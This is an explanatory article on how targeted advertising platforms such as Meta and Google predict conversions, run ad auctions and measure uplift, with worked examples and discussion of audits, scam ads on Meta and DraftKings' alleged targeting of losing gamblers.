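# How targeted advertising can change individual minds with models of whole populations

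## What an advertising platform sells and what it knows about people

Targeted advertising means choosing which ad to show a person using data about that person or about people who resemble them. The practice is older than the internet. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1990s campaign in which Subaru courted LGBT buyers with coded licence plates on the cars in its ads, and describes digital advertising as a change in magnitude and precision rather than in kind. A magazine advertiser could choose a readership, but a platform, the company that runs the service where ads appear, chooses which ad each person sees.

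Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported $64.6 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026).

"Manipulation-as-a-service" is the charge that advertising platforms let anyone with a budget buy a change in other people's behaviour or beliefs, without anyone involved needing to know or understand those people. Manipulation is a disputed word, but *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines it well enough for the online case, as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. The charge concerns ordinary advertising and has little to do with the "Manipulation Service Providers" that NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, has studied. Those providers sell likes, comments and shares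 to people who want to look popular or flood a debate.

### One ad, from the order to the report

Hogan and colleagues illustrate the process with an advertiser that sells meal kits. The company registers a campaign, which is a set of ads for one target audience, in this case busy people looking for a convenient meal. The campaign contains two ads because the company wants to find out which works better. Ad A shows a family with children, and ad B shows no children.

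The advertiser also picks a campaign objective, the result it wants. Google offers sales, leads (contact details of possible customers) and website traffic, among others, and optimises the campaign for the one chosen. Jon Loomer's *Meta Campaign Objectives*, a guide for practitioners, lists six for Meta: awareness, traffic, engagement, leads, app promotion and sales. The objective determines which optimisation methods the advertiser can then choose from. The meal-kit company's objective is sales, and the action it pays to bring about, a subscription, is called the conversion.

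When somebody opens a web page with space for an ad, the page sends the platform a request that contains data about the site and an identifier for the visitor. (On Facebook or Instagram, the platform fills space in its own feed, so there is no outside site.) The platform then runs a targeting model and an auction among the advertisers who want the space. According to Social Media Today's summary of an account Facebook once gave of its own system, the advertiser's choice of audience determines who is eligible to see an ad, and the auction determines which of the eligible ads appears. Jon Loomer (2025) explains that the highest bidder on Meta can lose because Meta also estimates how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants. The winning ad appears on the screen, and each showing to one person is called an impression.

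Some days later the person subscribes to the meal kit, probably on a different website, and the advertiser usually reports this to the platform. Instagram tells its users that advertisers and other partners send Meta data about people's activity on their websites and apps, and about some offline purchases. The platform can then match the subscription to an earlier impression, a step called attribution. A common rule, "last touch", gives the credit to the most recent impression from the campaign. The rule doesn't test whether the ad caused the subscription, so the campaign also gets credit for a person who had already decided to subscribe and scrolled past the ad the evening before.

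Finally, the platform adds up the attributed conversions of everyone who saw the campaign and reports the totals to the advertiser. Suppose each ad had 50,000 impressions, with 400 conversions for ad A and 250 for ad B. The company will probably put its next budget into ads aimed at parents. It has learned something about its market but nothing about the person in the example, whose subscription is one of the 400 conversions.

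### Three meanings of "only aggregates"

The claim that an advertising platform deals only in aggregates can mean three things: that the platform trains its models on pooled data, that advertisers receive only totals, or that nobody holds a record of the individual. On large platforms today, the first is usually true, the second is often true, and the third is rarely true. A defender who says the system deals only in aggregates and a critic who says it follows every individual can therefore both be right.

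An advertising platform almost has to pool data from many people. Meta (2025) says its main advertising model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), learns from billions of encounters between users and ads on its services every day. Very few of these encounters lead to a click or a conversion. Most people have never subscribed to a meal kit, for example, so their own history contains no example to predict from, and the platform has to use data from other people to estimate whether they will subscribe. GEM also applies patterns from one service to another, so reactions to video ads on Instagram improve predictions for the Facebook feed.

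A model that Meta trained on everyone still needs facts about the person it is applied to. The platform learns the model from training data, then applies it to targeting data, the facts about one person. An insurer similarly works out a risk table from thousands of past customers, then looks up one applicant's age and smoking habits. GEM's inputs include a person's activity history, age and location. In its summary of Meta's systems, Social Media Today draws the same distinction between GEM, which analyses how users overall respond to ads, and Andromeda, which learns each user's preferences. The same click can serve as both kinds of data. It helps to choose the next ad for the person who made it and, since Meta retrains its models continuously, soon becomes a tiny part of the training data for the model applied to everybody else.

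According to ConductAtlas' copy of the *Meta Privacy Policy*, Meta gives advertisers reports on the kinds of people who saw an ad and on how it performed, but withholds names and email addresses unless the person gives permission. Very small totals can also be withheld. Branch, a firm that measures campaigns, warns its customers that results credited to Meta come back empty when they fall below a minimum threshold. Advertisers do receive names, email addresses and phone numbers from lead campaigns, which are designed to collect them, as the software vendor Plai describes. A meal-kit company also knows who its subscribers are, because it has to deliver the boxes, but it does not get a list of the people who saw the ad and did nothing.

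Totals can still be informative. The company in Hogan and colleagues' example finds that its busy customers tend to be new parents. It can then test whether busy new parents prefer healthy meals, and continue with as many further tests as it is willing to pay for. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, does not prevent the company from learning about groups in this way and is not meant to.

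Advertising platforms keep records of individuals, by their own descriptions. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a two-stage system. In the first stage, a large model compresses a long history of a user's actions, up to thousands of clicks, views and purchases, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the history. Meta computes and stores this summary for each user in advance, before any advertiser has asked for anything. It leaves information about particular ads out of this stage so that the summary can be combined with any ad. In the second stage, a faster model combines the summary with the user's latest activity and the candidate ads, then ranks the ads.

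Meta also tries to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing for investors, describes how the company matches accounts within and across its services using signals such as device information, IP addresses and user names. The filing says Meta does this to count users, with an error of around 3%, so it is not evidence about how Meta selects ads, but it does show that the company can link accounts that belong to one person. Users can see part of their individual record in Meta's explanation of why an ad appeared, which lists the advertiser's choices separately from the user's activity. Gizmodo reported that this activity includes visits to other websites and the use of other apps.

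A platform doesn't always need to hold a record of a person to target an ad. Contextual advertising matches the ad to the page and needs no history of the reader. Some newer designs do part of the targeting on the person's own device, where the record can stay.

### A goal and a budget

In 2013, Facebook expected advertisers to have some idea of who their customers were. Ge (2013), an engineering manager at the company, wrote in *More Relevant Ads in News Feed*, "Marketers tell us which people they think will be interested in their ad." A restaurant, for instance, might ask to reach people who lived nearby.

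In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, an on-stage interview from 2025, Meta's chief executive described an "end goal" in which a business states its objective, says how much a result is worth to it and connects a bank account, after which "we just deliver as many results as we can". Some of this was still a plan. Zuckerberg expected Meta to produce something like 4,000 versions of an ad for a business without its own agency and test which worked best. Meta had already changed how it targeted ads, however. A business that believes its product will appeal to women of a certain age can still say so, but Meta treats this as a hint and encourages advertisers not to restrict the search to that group, because it thinks its AI can probably find interested people better than they can.

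The platform sells optimisation as a service, for which the advertiser supplies a goal and money. Neither the advertiser nor, more surprisingly, the platform needs a theory of why anybody responds. Meta's engineers used to design by hand many of the features and combinations of features that their models used, but the 2026 system learns these combinations directly from the data. It can give a woman a high probability of subscribing because histories like hers have tended to precede a subscription, even if nothing in it corresponds to a thought like "this woman is tired and has small children".

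Advertisers and platforms both gain when the optimisation works. *#DigitalDeceit*, a report on the technology behind online political propaganda, emphasises this alignment of economic interests. Meta measures its engineering by this shared gain, crediting GEM with 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. But advertisers often can't see clearly what they are buying. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) found that recent gains in transparency were piecemeal and too small for advertisers to make informed decisions about where to spend, even when they wanted to behave ethically.

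### The Digital Influence Machine

*Weaponizing the Digital Influence Machine* (Nadler, Crain and Donovan, 2018), published by the research institute Data & Society in October 2018, was an early statement of the worry. It uses the term "Digital Influence Machine" for the infrastructure of data collection and targeting that platforms, publishers and other intermediaries had built for advertisers. Clients can use it to build detailed profiles of consumers, reach chosen audiences across devices and settings, and adjust campaigns automatically, with live feedback on who should see the message, when, where and in what form.

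All of this is as useful to a political campaign as it is to a shoe shop. Nadler and colleagues call it weaponization when someone uses an advertising system to "prioritize vulnerability over relevance". They document three strategies that political actors use: rallying supporters by suggesting that their identity is under threat, splitting an opponent's coalition, and borrowing techniques of influence from behavioural science. One of their proposed remedies would require platforms to get people's explicit consent before showing them a political ad that is part of a split test, the kind of comparison the meal-kit company ran.

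According to the summary of *Weaponizing the Digital Influence Machine*, weaponized targeting will "rarely, if ever" change deeply held beliefs. It aims to amplify people's existing resentments and anxieties, make some concerns more prominent than others, sow distrust among possible allies, and nudge decisions such as whether to vote or attend a rally. A small advantage like this might be enough in a close election. The size of the effect remains an open question because the evidence is a record of what campaigns tried.

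The strategist in this account deliberately looks for a weak point, but nobody has to do so under the arrangement that Zuckerberg describes. If people who are short of money respond more often to ads for expensive loans, a model that ranks ads by the probability of a response will tend to show them more of those ads. A count of conversions does not show whether the loans are relevant to these people or the people are vulnerable to them, although the difference matters a great deal.

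### Behaviour, attitude and belief

Talk of "changing minds" tends to blur the distinction between behaviour, attitudes and beliefs. Behaviour is what a person does, an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, and a belief is something the person takes to be true. These can change separately. A voter who stays at home on election day may have the same opinions as before, and a new subscriber to a meal kit may think no better of meal kits than they did last week.

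Advertisers mostly pay for behaviour, because the platform can observe and count it. Partial exceptions include Google's campaigns for "awareness and consideration" and Meta's awareness objective, which Brandwatch's *Choosing Facebook Campaign Objectives in Advertise* describes as targeting the people most likely to remember the ad. But people can remember an ad without believing it. An ad may well work by changing a belief, as when somebody learns that a product exists or what it costs, but the platform can collect its fee whether or not any belief changes.

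The charge of manipulation-as-a-service can now be broken into five claims:

- The system optimises behaviour.
- It learns how to do so from populations.
- It can respect privacy while doing so, at least in the sense that the advertiser learns nothing about any particular person.
- It still changes individuals, some of whom do things that they would not have done without the ad.
- It does not change them by argument, that is, by openly offering reasons that they can weigh and reject.

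In their own documents, the platforms largely accept the claims about behaviour and populations. Whether the claim about privacy is true depends on what a privacy guarantee is supposed to cover. Showing that an ad changes individuals requires a comparison with people who did not see it, and an attribution report does not contain one. The claim about argument is the hardest to settle by measurement, because an ad that truthfully states a low price gives its reader a reason to buy.

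## How the behaviour of many people decides which ad one person sees

Before it shows an ad, a platform estimates the probability that this person will convert after seeing it. This estimate, the predicted action rate, largely determines who sees which ad. Logistic regression is the simplest model that can produce it, and large platforms relied on it not long ago. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan et al., 2013) describes a logistic regression model from Google that predicts clicks. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He et al., 2014) combines logistic regression with decision trees. Today's neural networks are much larger but make the same kind of estimate. Logistic regression is easier to follow because a reader can check it with a pocket calculator.

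### Learning from logged impressions

The platform starts with a log in which each row is one impression. A row holds facts about the person, the ad and the moment, together with an outcome, y, which is 1 if the person converted within a set period and 0 if not. The meal-kit campaign had 100,000 impressions and 650 conversions, so its log has 650 ones and 99,350 zeros. A real platform pools the logs of many campaigns.

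The facts have to become numbers, known as features. One feature might be 1 if the person opened a recipe site this week and 0 otherwise. If x stands for the list of features, the model computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w·x)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature, and w·x means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The number b is the baseline score of somebody whose features are all 0. The rest of the formula turns the score, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1.

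Training means finding the values of b and w that fit the log best. The usual measure of fit is log loss. For one impression, the loss is −ln(p) if the person converted and −ln(1 − p) if they did not, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. Suppose the model gives somebody a 4.7% chance of subscribing. If that person ignores the ad, the loss is about 0.05, but if they subscribe, it is about 3. If the model had given them a 0.25% chance and they subscribed, the loss would have been about 6.

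The computer works through the log and, after each impression, changes the weight of every feature that was present in proportion to y − p. When the prediction is 4.7%, a conversion raises each of these weights by 0.953 units and a non-conversion lowers it by 0.047, so one conversion offsets about twenty non-conversions. The weights settle when these changes cancel out. The predicted probabilities for all the impressions in which the person had opened a recipe site then add up to the number of conversions among those impressions.

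The weight on "opened a recipe site" therefore summarises what thousands of visitors to recipe sites did after seeing ads, so deleting one person's rows from the log would hardly change it.

### Scoring one person

Suppose training produced a baseline of −6, and a woman opens an app with space for an ad. Three features apply to her, worth 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5.

| Fact about the woman | Adds to the score | Score so far | Predicted action rate |
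|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | −6.0 | 0.25% |
| Opened a recipe site this week | 1.0 | −5.0 | 0.67% |
| Clicked an ad for grocery delivery this month | 1.5 | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| Is using a phone in the early evening | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4.7% |

The weights in this calculation come from the population, while x describes one person.

Together, three ordinary facts have made her predicted action rate about nineteen times as high. The effect of each fact depends on the others, because the model adds up their contributions before it converts the total into a probability. Using a phone in the early evening adds almost two percentage points here, but on its own it would have raised the rate only from 0.25% to 0.41%.

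Even so, the model puts the probability that she will not subscribe above 95%. It predicts that about 47 of every 1,000 people with her features will subscribe, but it cannot identify which 47. That is good enough for a company that sells impressions by the million. Some of the 47 would have subscribed without the ad, and separating them from the rest requires a causal estimate, which this model does not provide.

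### What Meta and Google use now

The main weakness of this small model is that it can only add up the weights of separate features. If recipe sites predict subscriptions among parents but not among students, a single weight for recipe sites will be wrong for both groups. The decision trees in the Facebook paper dealt with this by finding useful combinations of features automatically, and combining the trees with logistic regression beat either method alone by more than 3%. In the same paper, the most useful features were records of the user's past behaviour or the ad's past performance.

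Meta now relies on GEM, a model that predicts what people will do with ads. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), training takes several thousand of the latest graphics processors, and the amount of computation grew fourfold in twelve months. The title compares GEM with large language models only in size and engineering.

Meta also uses GEM to train its other ad models, which take on what GEM has learned. BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions* reports that Meta calls it the "central brain" of the system. The work is divided between large and small models partly for speed, because Meta has to retrieve and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds, and its systems process millions of candidates per second. A lightweight model discards most of the ads, and a more thorough one scores the few that remain.

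Google's help pages for advertisers describe a similar service, Smart Bidding, which sets a separate bid for each auction based on how likely a conversion is or how much it will probably be worth. Its signals include the person's device and location, the time of day, and whether the person is on one of the advertiser's lists of past visitors. The advertiser can set a target, such as an average cost per sale, and leave the individual bids to Google.

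### The auction

An advertiser may bid an amount per subscription, but the platform has only impressions to sell. To compare bids for different actions, the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted action rate, which gives the expected value of one impression.

Suppose the meal-kit company bids $20 per subscription and a running-shoe shop bids $60 per purchase. The woman in the example has a 4.7% predicted chance of subscribing, so the impression is worth $0.94 to the meal-kit company. If her predicted chance of buying the shoes is 1%, the impression is worth $0.60 to the shop, and the meal kit wins even though its bid is a third as high. The next person has the same 1% chance of buying shoes but none of the three features that predict a meal-kit subscription. That impression is worth only $0.05 to the meal-kit company, so the shoe shop wins.

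Platforms then adjust for quality. In its guidance for advertisers, Meta defines an ad's "total value" as the bid times the estimated action rate, plus a term for quality. Signs of low quality include people hiding the ad and a headline that withholds information to get a click. If the platform took off 40 cents because many people had hidden the meal-kit ad, the ad's value for the woman would fall to $0.54, and she would see the shoe ad instead. Google also combines bids with estimates of quality, and it requires ads to meet minimum thresholds.

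In a simple version of the auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Without the quality penalty, the meal-kit company would pay $0.60 for the impression, or about $12.80 per expected subscription, well below its bid of $20. The price of reaching a person therefore depends on what the model predicts about that person and that ad. An advertiser pays less to reach people who resemble its past customers than to reach anyone else.

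### Audiences that no advertiser describes

An advertiser doesn't have to know what its customers have in common to find more people like them. With a lookalike audience, the advertiser uploads a list of existing customers and the platform finds other people who resemble them. The platform can do this with a logistic model. It labels the people on the list 1 and a random sample of other users 0, trains the model to tell them apart, and then scores every user in the country. If the meal-kit company uploads 2,000 subscribers and asks for the closest 1% of 50 million users, it gets an audience of 500,000 people without learning which features they were selected for.

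With broad targeting, the advertiser leaves even more to the platform, specifying only a country and perhaps a minimum age. An audience can still form quickly. Suppose the first 10,000 impressions are split equally between parents and people without children, and 40 of the parents subscribe but only 10 of the others do. The predicted action rates are then 0.8% and 0.2%. At a bid of $20, an impression is worth 16 cents for a parent and 4 cents for anyone else. If competing ads are usually worth about 10 cents, the meal kit ad will then win most of the auctions for parents but few for anyone else.

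In this example, parents were only four times as likely to respond, but the auction results in them seeing nearly all of the ads. Nobody chose to target parents, and the model may not even have a feature for parenthood, since bedtime browsing and visits to toy shops would predict responses almost as well.

The process can also reinforce itself, because the log contains outcomes only for people who saw the ad. Once the system stops showing the meal kit to people without children, it collects little new evidence about them. If the first few thousand who saw the ad were unusual, the system may keep making wrong predictions about the rest. Platforms reduce this problem by showing some ads to people for whom the prediction is uncertain, which costs a little money and improves the data.

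### Audits of neutral targeting

Outsiders can't inspect the models, but they can buy ads and see who gets them. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues did this on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They ran ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and changed only the content. Facebook reports the gender of an ad's audience but not its race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina to build audiences in which Black and white users lived in different regions. They could then work out the racial split from the regional totals.

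The best-known results came from ads for real jobs, all aimed at the same people. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi company jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

Ali and colleagues tested whether this skew arose because men clicked more on the lumber ads and the system responded to their clicks. They used pictures that were almost completely transparent, so a person saw a blank square while software could still recognise, say, a football match or a make-up brush. Facebook delivered these invisible pictures to men and women in much the same proportions as the visible ones. Since nobody could react to a picture they could not see, the platform must have predicted from the content who would be interested. Competition also played a part. Ads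 with larger daily budgets reached a larger share of women, which fits the explanation that other advertisers were paying more to reach women and that small budgets bought the cheaper impressions.

*Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), by many of the same researchers, tested ads with content from the Trump and Sanders campaigns, aimed at the same mixed audiences. Facebook delivered the ads mainly to people whose politics it judged to match and charged more to reach people on the other side, as one would expect from the auction arithmetic above. The effect was strongest for small budgets. The skew remained when users saw an identical, neutral ad about voting and only Facebook's software received the partisan web page behind it. A campaign may not notice that it is paying more to reach its opponents' supporters.

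A job ad may reach more men than women because more men are qualified for the job, so a skewed audience isn't always evidence of unfairness. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) accounts for this by pairing ads for jobs that need the same qualifications at companies whose workforces differ. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men. On Facebook, the audiences for the paired ads differed in the same way as the workforces. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that whether prediction from past behaviour produces a skew depends partly on the system's design. In 2024, the same three researchers found that the audience Meta chose for for-profit college ads had a higher share of Black users than the audience it chose for comparable public university ads.

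Removing the sensitive feature does not solve the problem, because other features carry the same information. In a 2019 legal settlement, Facebook agreed to offer a version of lookalike audiences that ignored age, gender and some other traits. Sapiezynski and colleagues compared the two versions in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022) and found that the modified tool could still produce audiences biased in much the same way.

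Ali and colleagues came closest to the subject of manipulation in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023). They recruited 132 people, collected their Facebook ads over three months and classified more than 32,000 of them. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see problematic ads, which included scams and clickbait. For 22% of the problematic ads, the advertiser had not specified an audience, so the researchers concluded that the platform's delivery system was responsible for a good part of the difference. The panel was small and, unlike the experiments with purchased ads, couldn't isolate a single cause. But it recorded what real people saw, while those experiments could only track where the researchers' own ads went.

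### Finding susceptible people without looking for them

The same mechanism can find people who are easy to exploit. For example, an ad for a worthless memory supplement might persuade 5% of people who are frightened about their memory to buy it, but only 0.5% of everyone else. The platform has no record of who is frightened, but it does have browsing histories. These might show a pattern that is common among frightened people, such as late-night visits to health forums. In this example, 40% of users with the pattern are frightened, compared with 2% of the rest.

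The predicted action rate for people with the pattern is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or 2.3%. For the others it is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 0.6%. The model scores people with the pattern almost four times as high, so most of the ads will go to them in the auction. Fear appears nowhere in the model and affects the result only because it makes people more likely to buy and leaves traces in their behaviour.

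The calculation would be the same if the pattern indicated a love of cooking and the ad were for a kitchen knife. This makes it hard to infer bad intentions from a bad outcome, and it means good intentions do little to prevent one. A company that wants to avoid exploiting frightened people has to measure something other than response, such as later complaints, refunds or signs of distress, and let that measurement override the prediction of who will respond. Protecting vulnerable people may therefore require the company to identify them, which many of them would not welcome.

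### Scam ads on Meta

A Reuters investigation by Jeff Horwitz, published on November 6, 2025, shows how this works with fraudulent ads. It is based on internal Meta documents from several years, and the text is available in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system tries to match ads to people's interests.

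In a logistic model, a click on a dubious investment ad becomes a feature of the person who clicked. If that feature has a weight of 1.5, it multiplies the odds that the person will respond to the next such ad by about 4.5, which raises a predicted action rate of 0.5% to 2.2%. Someone who clicked out of curiosity, or to check whether the offer was genuine, looks the same in the log as someone who was about to send money.

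According to the documents, Meta also uses automated systems to estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and it bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Below that threshold, a likely scammer can keep advertising but has to pay more to win auctions. Meta's staff called these surcharges "penalty bids".

A penalty of this kind should reduce the number of scam ads overall, but it may protect people who have already clicked on one the least. In an invented example, a scammer bids $30 per response, the penalty halves the bid's value, and competing ads are worth 25 cents per impression. For a person with a predicted action rate of 0.5%, the scam ad is worth 7.5 cents after the penalty and loses. For a person whose rate has risen to 2.2% after a click, it is worth 33 cents and wins. Reuters did not report how large the real penalties are or how many extra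 scam ads people see after a click.

The best-known figures in the investigation come from Meta itself, which projected in late 2024 that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. According to another document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

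Meta disputes how Reuters presented this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Stone said that tests of penalty bids had found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, which counts against the suspicion that Meta introduced the bids to profit from fraud.

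In his quoted replies, Stone does not dispute that people who click on scam ads tend to see more of them. None of the documents Reuters described suggests that anyone at Meta wanted this. It happens because Meta treats clicks as evidence of interest and lets advertisers who are probably fraudulent bid in the auction unless it is almost certain of the fraud.

### DraftKings and its losing customers

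*DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising* (Nishar, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accuses DraftKings, an American online sports betting and casino company, of deliberately targeting gamblers who lose. DraftKings is the advertiser in this case rather than the platform, and it has its own records of every bet its customers make. According to the article, it trains a machine learning model on these records to find losing gamblers, then sends them promotions to bring them back for more bets that it expects them to lose. The EFF sees this as an extreme case of a general problem, and argues for a ban on all advertising that relies on records of people's behaviour.

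The EFF's account depends on a New York Times investigation published on September 19, 2026. *NYT* (Tupikova, 2026), a summary for the trade publication iGaming Times, gives more detail about the model. The model, which DraftKings built in 2023, ranked the customers of its online casino by their expected losses for each promotion, and DraftKings directed bonuses to the customers who ranked highest. The company also shelved a model of harm to customers.

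Meta's click model could favour victims of fraud by accident, because it predicts responses and some responses come from people who are being cheated. The system that the Times described predicts losses directly, but even this model needs no concept of addiction. A casino's revenue is what its players lose, so ranking customers by expected revenue produces nearly the same list as ranking them by expected losses. A team could therefore build such a system while thinking only about revenue. The shelved model matters because a separate estimate of harm could have overridden the ranking.

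DraftKings confirms in a job advert that it predicts what customers will do. The advert, *Analyst I, Predictive Customer Modeling*, is for someone to build models that "forecast customer behavior and drive revenue outcomes", and the tasks include "optimizing promotional impact". Many retailers could have written the same advert, and it contains nothing about losing customers.

*Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) describes a test of the company by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. A reporter deliberately bet like a problem gambler and received VIP status. The app's design and promotions continued to encourage betting after the reporter switched on tools meant to slow users down. This is direct evidence of how DraftKings treated one customer, but it does not show whether a model or an employee made the decision, or how often the same thing happens to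 others.

The claims in court remain allegations. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* reports on a proposed class action in Massachusetts. The plaintiffs allege that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose, then tempts them with promotions. Baltimore has sued DraftKings and its competitor FanDuel. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1427*, the city alleges that the companies used predictive models, push notifications and VIP programmes to exploit vulnerable bettors, including people who showed signs of gambling disorder.

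Tupikova (2026) writes in *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* that the state's gaming commission told its staff to question DraftKings and survey every licensed operator. Pearson reports that in October, Louisiana's gaming board postponed renewing DraftKings' five-year licence, partly because of the two investigations, and gave the company a four-month temporary permit.

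DraftKings told three Democratic members of Congress that it does not target customers who are likely to lose (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). It did not give them figures on losses and revenue. The denial could be sincere if the company thinks of its model as predicting revenue. A table showing how much customers at each score had lost, and how many bonuses they had received, would do more to settle whether DraftKings targets these customers than a description of what the model is for.

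## How platforms estimate whom an ad will change

A model can give a woman a 4.7% chance of subscribing to a meal kit after she sees an ad, but the advertiser also needs to know her chance of subscribing without it. If that chance is 4.6%, showing her the ad is almost a waste of money. Marketers call the difference between the two probabilities uplift:

u(x) = P(act | ad, x) − P(act | no ad, x)

The first term is the predicted action rate, where x again stands for the facts about a person. The second term concerns people who did not see the ad, and a log of impressions does not include them.

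Suppose an advertiser can afford to reach 1,000 people and has to choose between two groups. In group A, 10% of people buy if they see the ad and 9% buy if they don't. In group B, 3% buy with the ad and 1% without it. A response model, which predicts who will act, ranks group A higher because it would produce 100 purchases, compared with 30 in group B. But 90 of those 100 people would have bought anyway, so the ad would cause only 10 purchases in group A and 20 in group B. An uplift model, which predicts how much the ad changes behavior, ranks group B higher. If the ads cost $600, an attribution report will show a cost of $6 per purchase in group A and $20 in group B, but the cost per purchase caused by the ads is $60 in group A and $30 in group B.

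Marketers sort people into four groups by whether they would do what the advertiser wants, such as buy a product or keep a subscription, with and without seeing an ad. "Persuadables" act only if they see the ad. "Sure things" act either way, and "lost causes" don't act either way. "Sleeping dogs" act only if they don't see it, like a subscriber who has forgotten about a monthly payment and cancels when an email mentions it. "Persuadables" include anyone the ad causes to act, whether it gives them a good reason or exploits a weakness.

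*Free Lunch! Retrospective Uplift Modeling for Dynamic Promotions Recommendation within ROI Constraints* (2020) describes a trial in which the travel site Booking.com offered a free benefit to every customer in a randomly chosen group. The offer clearly increased bookings but lost money overall, because the site had to pay for the benefit whenever a customer booked, including the "sure things" who would have booked without it.

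### One person, one outcome

The effect of an ad on one person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is what the person does after seeing the ad and Y(0) is what they do without it. Each value is 1 if the person acts and 0 if they don't. *Incremental Profit per Conversion* (2023) distinguishes this individual effect from u(x), the average effect among people with characteristics x. Researchers can estimate the average, but they can never observe the individual effect, because each person either sees the ad on a given occasion or does not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining incrementality*, traces every complication in measuring ad effects back to it.

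More data about the person does not solve the problem. A platform might have a woman's messages, purchases, sleep and heart rate for the past ten years. If she sees the meal-kit ad and subscribes, she is either a persuadable or a sure thing, and the platform cannot tell which from those records. A detailed psychological theory might predict what she would do with and without the ad, but the platform could check only one of the two predictions.

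The platform can instead find people who resemble her, show the ad to a random half of them, and compare the halves to get the ad's average effect on people like her. Matching people on more facts makes the resemblance closer but leaves fewer people to compare, and if the platform uses every fact it has, she is the only person left in the group.

Showing her the ad on Monday and withholding it on Tuesday does not solve this problem either, because the comparison works only if nothing relevant has changed between the two days. By Tuesday she has already seen the ad, and she may have subscribed, been paid or gone shopping.

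An average can also hide people whom the ad deterred. Suppose that in an experiment, 6 in 100 people buy with the ad and 4 in 100 buy without it, an uplift of 2 percentage points. The table shows two populations that would each produce this result.

| People per 100 | Two moved, none deterred | Five moved, three deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | 2 | 5 |
| Certain to act | 4 | 1 |
| Put off by the ad | 0 | 3 |
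| Certain not to act | 94 | 91 |
| **Buyers with the ad** (persuadable + certain to act) | 6 | 6 |
| **Buyers without the ad** (certain to act + put off) | 4 | 4 |

The experiment measures only the bottom two rows, but these limit how many people the ad could have caused to buy. That number must be at least 2 in 100, and at most 6, because only 6 bought after seeing the ad. If the ad caused all 6 to buy, it also deterred 4 people who would have bought without it.

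Splitting the results by type of person can narrow the range. Suppose half of the 100 people are parents, and the ad raises the number of buyers among them from 1 to 5 but lowers it among the others from 3 to 1. The overall uplift is still 2 points, but the ad must have moved at least 4 people and deterred at least 2. Further splits may narrow the range more, but they won't show which individuals the ad moved.

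A company can therefore know that its ad changed the behavior of at least 20 people in every 1,000 without being able to name any of them. The buyers may have an opinion about why they bought, but they can't be sure either, because they never experienced the same evening without the ad.

### Learning from people who did not see the ad

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised holdout, in which the platform withholds the ad from a random part of the audience. With enough people, the two groups should be alike in everything except the ad. Meta and Google both offer this under the name Conversion Lift. Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* sets a minimum of seven days for a study but typically recommends more than 14, because people may take a while to buy.

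Many people in the test group never see the ad, because they don't open the app or another advertiser wins the auction. Suppose each group has a million people, the ad reaches half of the test group, and the test group makes 6,000 purchases against 5,000 in the control group. The ad caused about 1,000 purchases among the 500,000 people who saw it, so the uplift for them was 0.2 percentage points. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) uses the same calculation, dividing the difference between the groups by the share of the test group that saw the ad.

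Simply comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't can mislead, because the platform chose the first group partly for their likelihood of buying. Statistical adjustment does not reliably remove this difference. *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x* (Rijo, 2026) reports on 663 Facebook experiments in which researchers compared machine-learning estimates with randomised results. For "upper-funnel" outcomes, which are early steps towards a purchase, the median lift was 83% according to the models and 29% according to the randomised results.

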